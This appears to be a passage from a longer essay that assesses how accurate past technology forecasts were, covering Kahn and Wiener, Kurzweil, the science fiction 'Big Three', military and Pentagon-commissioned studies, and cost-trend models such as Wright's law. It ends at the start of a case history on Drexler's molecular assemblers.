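One of the most famous lists is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which took up long-range forecasting in the 1960s. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

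*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 a wrong prediction, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

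About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best rated included cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst rated was human hibernation for months or years, followed by nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Under the averaging rule, a forecast can fail even if most of the judges thought it had come true remarkably well. If five judges give it a 1 and the other three give it a 4, the average is 2.1, which is too high to pass. The judges disagreed a good deal about how many of the hundred forecasts had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

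Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that "a responsible opinion can be found" that each item was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions. This could mean they expected nearly all the items to arrive, or only that they thought nearly all had a good chance of arriving.

Muehlhauser favours the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put the hundred above 83%. If they gave each a 90% chance, their Brier score (lower is better) was

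0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

against 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. In defence of Kahn and Wiener, they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to cover the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, and not the list.

Accuracy also varied widely by field. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. If a fifth of the forecasts were in computers and communication, for example, the overall average implies that about 36% of the rest were correct.

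Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. The components of computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper. As costs fell, more people could afford to try new ideas and contribute improvements, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

That is some of the best evidence in any old list that trend extrapolation, a form of technical analysis, can work over thirty years. But Albright already knew which trends had lasted. Other trends looked just as impressive at the time, and a forecaster in 1967 who extended every steep one would have been right about computers but wrong about transport. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler pointed out that the top speed of travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to about 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958 and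 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. Airliners still fly at about the speed they did when he wrote.

The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so widespread business use within 33 years was easy to predict. Nobody asked other experts of the time to rate the same hundred items, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from good method and how much from easy questions.

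### Kurzweil's count and the volunteers' count

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, built the first scanner able to read any typeface and developed commercial speech recognition systems. He based his forecasts on the same trend that Albright credits. He argues that computing and many other technologies improve exponentially, and that this progress feeds on itself. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later decades.

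In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov wrote that seven of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He called 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That makes 102 out of 108, or 94%. In another count he gave himself 127 out of 147, or 86%.

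The British researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a more independent score. He first picked ten of the 2009 predictions at random and judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers, who rated 172 separate predictions from the book as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also rated them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

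| Year and assessors | True or weakly true | Can't decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Armstrong still called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" for the 2009 set, though very bad at assessing himself. He argued that specific predictions can fail in many more ways than they can succeed, so getting 30% right is much better than chance. This is plausible, but nobody has worked out how many predictions on such a list would come true by chance.

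The table shows shares of individual ratings, so a prediction that half the volunteers call true and half call false adds to both columns. Armstrong's *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* instead averages the ratings for each prediction. Of the 105 predictions for 2019, only three averaged closer to "true" than to "weakly true", and 32 averaged at or beyond the midpoint between "weakly false" and "false".

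Some of the successes had little to do with technology. The volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told them to ignore how trivial or specific a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The second-highest-rated prediction was more impressive for 1999. Kurzweil wrote that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, yet databases would record almost everything they did.

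The 2019 predictions, made twenty years ahead, did worse than the 2009 predictions, made ten years ahead. Kurzweil may have foreseen the right technologies but expected them too soon. Most of his 2019 predictions will be true in 2029 if he is always ten years early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Neither result would make the forecasts useful to someone who had to act on the dates. Kurzweil says he began studying technological change because companies so often fail by releasing products at the wrong time.

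### One prediction scored two ways

Kurzweil's 94% and the volunteers' 42% are scores for the same chapter. Part of the gap could come from how they divided the text, since Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the book and Armstrong's volunteers rated 172.

One forecast was that by 2009 intelligent roads, able to guide self-driving cars, would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. There were no such highways in 2009. Scored as a single prediction, the forecast is false and earns 0 out of 1. If the scorer splits it at "though", the claim about highways is false and the claim about local roads is true, so it earns 1 out of 2. At least one of Armstrong's volunteers scored it this way, then wondered whether the second half deserved a point. Some readers replied that it only clarified the first half, while others thought it was a separate claim.

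Splitting compound predictions before scoring them can greatly raise a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 predictions, each combining a safe claim that always comes true with a bold claim that comes true a tenth of the time. Scoring each prediction as a whole gives 5 correct out of 50, or 10%, while scoring the two claims separately gives 55 correct out of 100, or 55%.

Splitting predictions can also lower a forecaster's score. If three predictions depend on a fourth, and the fourth fails, a scorer who splits them records four misses instead of one. On the 2019 list, all the volunteers agreed that five of Kurzweil's predictions were false. Each of the five required lifelike virtual reality or three-dimensional projection, so one large mistake counted as five misses.

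He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into the user's eyes. When challenged, he answered that such displays existed and that he had never called them common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that they were. IEEE Spectrum cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would reach only about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the industry, by 2015.

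A generous reading can make a forecast true but worthless. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. He was right if smartphones count, but the BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002. His listeners presumably took him to mean something more dramatic, and a fair score should use the meaning they would have understood at the time.

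### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology if they aren't chosen for having been right. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered them as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They are famous for their stories, so the choice did not favour good forecasters. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score only the predictions in the writers' nonfiction.

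Karnofsky explains the method in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Most had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. It then marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and offered readers $5 for each mistake they found. Karnofsky considered only predictions at least thirty years ahead and left the in-between ones out of his hit rates. The last column below counts them as failures.

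| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the middle category fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. In 1949 he had expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that doctors would probably still be looking for a cure, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

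Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. He called the three as a group mediocre but far from clueless, and in his title he called their record "fine". Arb's own summary, given in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, is that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Because no baseline exists, Arb's scorers tried to judge how difficult each prediction had been, on a scale from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something that no existing trend suggested. On predictions rated 4 or 5, leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. These ratings are a sensible attempt to separate insight from safe guesses, but the scorers already knew what had happened, and an idea that came true can look obvious afterwards. The scorers also changed their rating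 of Clarke's satellite prediction from 4 to 3 while Karnofsky was writing, and he disagreed with the change.

In Arb's figures, predictions that concerned only what technology would be able to do were correct more often than predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Across the three authors, 110 of the 216 capability predictions with a clear outcome were correct (51%), compared with 61 of the 173 others (35%). This fits the earlier point that it is harder to infer social change from a design than to infer whether the design will work.

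Karnofsky had a reason to hope that the old predictions had done well. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had told him that nobody can predict so far ahead. He answers that if novelists' casual guesses did tolerably well, AI forecasts on which researchers have spent thousands of hours deserve to be taken seriously. More effort may well improve forecasts, but by his account all three writers put very little into theirs, so the comparison provides no evidence of how much it helps.

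### Stricter scores and the choice of forecasters

Someone who accepts only clear predictions that came true as written will get much lower hit rates. In its file, Arb marked as right a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. It also marked as right a statement that people "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity, which can hardly fail because it says "may". A strict scorer would leave out both passages.

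Of the ratings given to Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12% were "true" without qualification. Karnofsky adds the "weakly true" ratings, which brings the total to 24%, and describes Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine".

Strict scoring gives no credit to a forecaster who gets five details right and one wrong, or who is right a year late. It also rewards people for saying as little as possible. The American economist Bryan Caplan reports that he won all of his first 23 public bets. He did this largely by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and then betting against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it is a poor guide to predicting the next great invention. Similarly, a sceptic who always says "not within ten years" can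 be right most of the time and still fail to predict the personal computer.

The choice of forecasters affects the hit rate as much as the scoring rules do. Professional futurists tend to become famous through bold predictions, so a sample of futurists will contain many bold predictions. The American physicist Michio Kaku, in *Visions* (1997), expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, predicted in *Futurewise* (1998) that homes would have a large number of telephone lines by 2005. Both predictions fail under any reasonable rule. A list of such predictions will have a far lower hit rate than Clarke's, which includes many cautious statements about rockets.

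### What the forecasters knew

A little technical knowledge could have prevented some of the futurists' misses. Dixon also predicted that calls would become so cheap that telephone companies would stop tracking them individually. An ordinary digital call carries 64,000 bits a second, so one minute takes 480,000 bytes. A record of who called whom, when and for how long fits into a few hundred bytes. Keeping the record is therefore a tiny part of the work of handling a call, and it gets cheaper along with the rest.

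Kurzweil made a similar mistake about life expectancy. In a 2001 essay he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue indefinitely. A plot of the figures would not have shown the acceleration his forecast required.

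By contrast, some people with detailed knowledge of an industry predicted its development well in advance. In internal memos from the 1990s, including Nathan Myhrvold's *Road Kill on the Information Highway* and Bill Gates's *The Internet Tidal Wave*, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software and so threaten Windows. They explained how this would happen, and they were largely right.

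These memos don't show that technical knowledge makes the difference, because people remember them for being right, just as they remember the famous mistakes for being wrong. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had equally good information but said in 2007 that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market. Kurzweil knew speech recognition as well as anyone, but he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it. Armstrong checked ten of the predictions himself and judged that one false. Kurzweil also had a commercial reason to expect a voice-operated typewriter to succeed, since he had founded a company in 1982 to build one. Heinlein had worked as an aeronautical engineer, but his predictions about space travel did badly.

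Knowledge seems most useful for spotting forecasts that can't be right, such as Dixon's on telephone records. It helps less in predicting when people will prefer a new product to the one they have. For example, voice recognition existed in 2009, but most people kept typing.

### Military forecasts for 2020

The highest hit rate comes from a 2018 study by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts about weapons and military equipment from the 1990s, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had led several authors to write about the warfare of 2020. Expert assessors then rated how far each forecast had come true, using only unclassified literature. Overall accuracy was about 76%, a figure Karnofsky also cites. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as destroying a target or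 moving a vehicle.

Experts can tell better than volunteers whether a technology works, but they may also be more willing to count it as having arrived when only a prototype exists, which most soldiers would not do. The assessors had to judge before 2020, when the outcomes could still change. Kott and Perconti concluded that such forecasts could help guide long-term research spending. Their laboratory does long-term research, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

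The forecasts probably had an advantage over Kurzweil's. Armed forces often take two decades to develop a major weapon, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could already see some of the equipment of 2020 being planned. The F-35 fighter, for example, grew out of a programme of that decade and entered service in 2015. Someone who wrote in 1995 that stealthy fighters would be in wide use by 2020 was partly reporting a funded plan.

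### Whether technical analysis improved the hit rate

In both Kott and Perconti's study and Albright's, forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things. The most likely explanation is the long fall in the cost of computing, which forecasters could measure. That doesn't mean the successful forecasters had measured it. Kahn and Wiener give each innovation about a line and don't explain how they arrived at it, so readers can't tell a careful extrapolation from a lucky guess.

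Kurzweil did extrapolate, and he still did badly on 2019. From the trend in computing power, he could estimate roughly how many calculations a dollar would buy, but not whether people would want displays in their glasses or manufacturers would build chips from carbon nanotubes, both of which he predicted. The more precisely he described the products, the further he went beyond the measurements. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of "pervasive business use of computers" was much less specific, so it stayed closer to the trend.

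To measure what technical analysis adds, a scorer would have to label each forecast by the reasoning behind it, ideally without knowing how it turned out, and then compare hit rates. None of these lists was scored that way, and small samples would make the result uncertain. Suppose 12 of 20 forecasts with analysis came true and 8 of 20 without it. If every forecast had a 50% chance, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. The two groups would also have to cover similar subjects. If someone forecast computers with analysis and hibernation without it, a difference in hit rates could come from the subjects rather than the analysis.

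The lists are more useful for judging claims of high accuracy. Kahn and Wiener apparently expected at least 83 of their hundred innovations to happen, and about 45 did. Kurzweil claimed 94% accuracy for predictions that independent readers scored at 30 to 42%. Hit rates between about a quarter and a half recur on the broad civilian lists, which were scored fairly leniently and had lead times of ten years or more. Someone who hears a confident forecast of this kind, and knows nothing else about it, therefore has good reason to be much less confident in it than the forecaster is. But a 40% hit rate on bold predictions is too high to justify dismissing them all.

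## Comparisons of forecasting methods

In 2011 American analysts began a study for the Pentagon that sorted old technology forecasts by method and compared how often each method succeeded. Other researchers have applied simple forecasting rules to old price data and compared the results with later prices. Both kinds of study support relying on measurement rather than opinion, but mostly for technologies that already have past data.

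### Forecasts sorted by method

Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, studied technology forecasts because the Pentagon wanted to know which ones to rely on when it planned research. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the first results, from about 300 forecasts. The analysts recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, lead time, field and type of publication. Only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

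Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. Albright had found the same for the computing forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list, and attributed it to the long fall in costs.

In 2012 the team enlarged its sample. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which 2,092 were specific enough to assess. It established what had happened for 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. About 38 to 39% of the technology forecasts the team studied that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those that looked further ahead.

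Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Expert panels produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, but they got the dates wrong more often. This is plausible, because specialists know which projects are under way but can't know how long the funding will last. However, if a forecast is judged only on whether its event ever happens, it becomes more likely to count as correct as more time passes.

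### The 2018 follow-up

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger test of long-range forecasts on subjects including technology, population and the economy. The plan was publicly registered before the work began, and only its list of source documents changed afterwards. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder to choose favourable tests after seeing the results.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes how analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and found 761 clear enough to assess. They looked for at least two independent sources on what had happened, but relied on a single authority for 15% of the forecasts they settled. They settled 435 forecasts and dropped 12 with extreme errors, which left 423. Only 128 of the settled forecasts were about technology.

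A forecast counted as a success if the event took place within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For an event predicted for 2000, a forecast made in 1990 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 1970 succeeded if it came between 1991 and 2009.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event happened at some point | Average error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
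| Trend with numbers | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Model | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

(Two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each are left out.)

Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion or scenarios, by more than chance would explain. They were also more accurate than forecasts based on models or non-numerical trends, but those differences could be due to chance.

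The experts succeeded only 17% of the time, while Mullins estimates that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time, so the table doesn't support her conclusion that every method did better than guessing. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing. The experts did not, but that doesn't show they did better. Numerical trends did beat guessing by a wide margin.

The experts' low score also comes mostly from RAND's 1964 Delphi study, which asked its panel about breakthroughs and supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts that the analysts judged right or wrong. Most of the numerical trends came from three documents on easier subjects. A NASA study of space technology got 19 of 28 forecasts right (68%), a United Nations study of urban and rural population got 17 of 40 (43%), and a United Nations study of agriculture got 2 of 10 (20%). The gap between the best and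 worst of these three is larger than the gap between the averages for numerical trends and expert opinion.

Some of the RAND forecasts are hard to grade. The panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the panel.

The events on the experts' list that did happen came on average about six years earlier than predicted. This average leaves out the two-thirds of the experts' forecasts whose events hadn't happened, so it doesn't refute the idea that experts promise too much too soon. Mullins's finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late has the same problem, because it rests on the 236 forecasts whose events had taken place. Both calculations omit technologies that still haven't arrived, which were clearly predicted too soon.

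Experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen in Fye and colleagues' sample, but not in the 2018 follow-up. There, only a third of the events experts predicted had happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in what was being predicted, because a growing city will usually reach a predicted size eventually, while a hoped-for breakthrough may never happen.

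Lead time also made little difference to the success rate in 2018, which was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 37% for longer ones. The 30% rule helps the longest forecasts, since it gives a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only six years. Errors can therefore grow with lead time while the success rate stays level. Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* also suggests that forecasts with long lead times can succeed, at least where governments have already funded the equipment.

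Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study it paid for. It cites a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The analysts marked the forecast wrong because employment had passed 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the 30% rule. They also included forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Comparing the success rate of these forecasts with that of random guesses of dates makes little sense.

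Together, these studies are moderate evidence that numerical trends give better dates than expert opinion does. They can't show how much better, because the trend-based forecasts and the expert forecasts were rarely about the same question.

### Testing a rule on old data

Researchers can test several methods on the same question by hindcasting, which means using old data to make forecasts whose outcomes are already known. For example, a researcher takes a product's prices up to 1990, applies a rule to predict the price in 2000, and compares the result with the actual price. She then repeats this from other starting years. Hindcasting can produce thousands of scored forecasts without a ten-year wait.

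In 2013 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik used hindcasting to compare six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

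The two rules did about equally well because production also tended to grow by a steady percentage each year. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and either rule will fit. Their predictions differ when production suddenly speeds up. If a government subsidy doubles production, Wright's law predicts that the price will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate. A good fit to past prices may therefore be little help in deciding whether to pay the subsidy.

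### How quickly the error grows

A price forecast is more useful with a range around it. In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wide the range should be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus random noise:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + *μ* + noise.

Here *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of *K*. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster adds *τ* × *μ* to today's log cost. If she estimated the drift from *m* past yearly changes, the standard deviation of her error is about

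*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*).

The error has two causes. Each future year adds a random shock, which accounts for the *τ* term under the root. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, and any error in that estimate repeats every year, which accounts for the *τ*² ÷ *m* term. A longer record reduces only the second kind of error.

Suppose a component costs $100 today. Over the past 30 years the drift has been −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and *K* has been 0.15. (Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules are similar.) The central forecast for the price in ten years is 100 × e⁻¹, or $37. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100 ÷ 30), or 0.55 on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying $37 by about 2.5 gives a range of $15 to $91, which has a 90% chance of containing the true price.

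| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range | Chance the price is below $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $70 to $116 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | $61 | $33 to $110 | 30% |
| 10 | $37 | $15 to $91 | 71% |
| 20 | $14 | $3 to $56 | 93% |

Suppose an entrepreneur predicts that a new product will be affordable in five years because this component will have fallen to the $50 the product requires. Based on the trend, there is a 30% chance that the price will be that low by then. The central forecast reaches $50 after about seven years, and there is a 29% chance that the price will still be too high after ten. A steady trend with thirty years of data can therefore support the claim that the price will probably fall to $50 eventually, but not a precise date.

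With only five years of data and the same drift and noise, the ten-year range is much wider, from about $10 to $142, so the forecaster can't be confident that the price will fall.

Real ranges should be wider still, because Farmer and Lafond found that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They allowed for this in a fuller version of the model and used it to hindcast 53 technologies. The errors grew with lead time roughly as the model predicted.

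However, these technologies had clearly fallen in cost and had years of recorded prices. An invention that failed in its third year has no such record. The results therefore apply to established technologies and would overstate the prospects of a typical new one.

### Experts and models on the same technologies

Nagy, Farmer and their co-authors compared forecasting rules with one another. In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared rules with human experts. They gathered expert elicitations on the future costs of six energy technologies, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range. They then used Moore's law and Wright's law to make forecasts from the same past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

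The models did better overall than the experts. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although nobody can yet say whether those ranges are too narrow. This comparison is fairer than the one Mullins could make, because the experts and the models forecast the same things, but it is still small. The 2019 costs of all six technologies also reflected some of the same policies and market conditions, so they aren't six independent tests.

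Nearly all the forecasts that Meng and her co-authors studied, from both experts and models, underestimated how far costs would fall. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, by contrast, mostly failed because he expected too much too soon. This may be partly because the forecasts in Meng's study covered the price of equipment that people were already buying, while Kurzweil often predicted products that nobody had yet sold.

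Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts that were too cautious. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental advisory body, repeatedly published scenarios in which yearly installations of solar panels levelled off, but installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not predictions. This distinction is reasonable, but readers who treated the scenarios as forecasts would have badly underestimated solar power.

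Large models used in climate policy were wrong about cost in a similar way. In 2022 Way, Farmer and two co-authors examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and none was above 6% a year, or 46% over the decade. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year, or 80% over the decade. Extending the 10% yearly fall in module prices since 1980 would have given a drop of 65%, which is also too low but much closer.

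These models were far more detailed than a straight line on a graph. They went wrong partly because modellers had built in minimum costs and limits on how fast solar power could spread, to represent technical and practical obstacles. In effect, the modellers did technical analysis and found obstacles that turned out not to matter much. Comparing the models' output with the simple trend would have alerted them that they were predicting a sharp slowdown in progress, which needed a good reason.

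Forecasters should not expect rapid progress in every technology. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules with coal and nuclear power. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend. The cost of nuclear power has generally risen since the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. A forecaster in 1960 who expected all new energy technologies to become steadily cheaper would have been right about solar power but wrong about nuclear power.

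### Technologies with no record

Forecasters usually extrapolate when they have good data and ask experts when they don't. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, note that the choice of method depends partly on the data and experts available. Experts therefore tend to get the harder questions, so comparing hit rates can make them look less skilful than they are.

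This effect could be large. Suppose trend forecasts and expert forecasts are both right 60% of the time for technologies with a steady record and 20% of the time for those without one. If 80% of the trend forecasts but only 20% of the expert forecasts are about technologies with a steady record, the trend forecasts will be right 52% of the time overall and the expert forecasts 28%, only because the questions were different.

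Hindcasting avoids this when experts and models forecast the same technologies, but it only works for technologies that have a historical record. Even for those, careful tests are scarce. Tsai and colleagues searched for studies published since 1990 that extrapolated a technology's performance. They began with 5,498 articles, read 327 in full and kept 25. To qualify, a study had to describe its data and methods clearly and test its forecasts on data held back from the fitting.

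A first-of-its-kind machine has no price history to extend. Nobody can calculate the drift in the cost of fusion power stations, because nobody has sold one. A forecaster could borrow a rate from another technology, but the forecast would then depend on which technology they chose. Something that costs $100 today would cost about $14 in twenty years at solar's rate, but still about $100 if its cost had no trend, like coal's. Choosing a reference class for the outside view poses the same difficulty.

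Forecasters can also extrapolate from a component's past trend. The price of superconducting tape, for instance, could help predict when a compact reactor's magnets will be affordable. It doesn't indicate whether the plasma will stay stable or the divertor will survive, so it can show that a forecast date is too early but not that the machine will be ready by then.

Experts may be most useful for judging when a trend will not continue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, tested whether a crowd of forecasters could tell when a metric would depart from its past trend. Early results were encouraging, but they covered only 16 questions, too few to settle the matter. The National Research Council also warns against relying on historical data alone.

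### Why a trend continues or stops

A measured trend shows how fast something has been improving, but to judge whether the trend will continue, a forecaster also needs to know what has been causing the improvement. For example, in 1990 a leading Intel chip for personal computers ran at 33 megahertz, or 33 million cycles a second. By late 2004 Intel was selling one that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 115 times as fast. At that rate, chips would have run at more than 400 gigahertz in 2018, but Intel's fastest desktop chips that year reached about 5 gigahertz.

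The earlier gains in speed had depended on lowering the voltage. Smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so a faster chip did not have to produce much more heat per square millimetre. By the mid-2000s, transistors were so small that lowering the voltage further let too much current leak through them when they were switched off. Higher speeds then produced more heat than a computer could easily remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, because that trend did not depend on raising the speed.

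People who extend a trend in AI, such as METR's task horizon, also have to ask what is driving it and whether that can continue.

Explanations can be wrong too, as the solar models were about minimum costs. They are most useful when they identify something people can measure before the trend ends. An engineer in 2000 who understood why chips were getting faster could have watched voltage and leakage current, while someone with only a graph of chip speeds had no warning until speeds stopped rising.

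## Three case histories: molecular assemblers, driverless cars and AI radiologists

Averages over hundreds of forecasts don't show how any one of them went wrong. A case history can show who predicted a date for a technology, what they based it on, and what a careful listener could have checked at the time. People confidently predicted dates for molecular assemblers, driverless cars and AI radiologists, and in each case some useful technical analysis was already public.

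### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Chemists usually mix substances and rely on random collisions instead. Drexler pointed to living cells as evidence that assemblers could work, since a cell's ribosomes already make proteins by joining small molecules in the order that genetic instructions specify.

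Readers sometimes thought Drexler was promising a machine that could make anything. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading. In the text, Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

He did the detailed engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). One worry was that heat would shake a tiny mechanical arm too much for it to place a molecule accurately. The typical size of the shaking is

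*σ* = √(*k*_B × *T* ÷ *s*),

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the arm. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, *σ* is about 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could reliably reach the right atom. Drexler made similar calculations for bearings, gears and mechanical computers, and sketched a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour.

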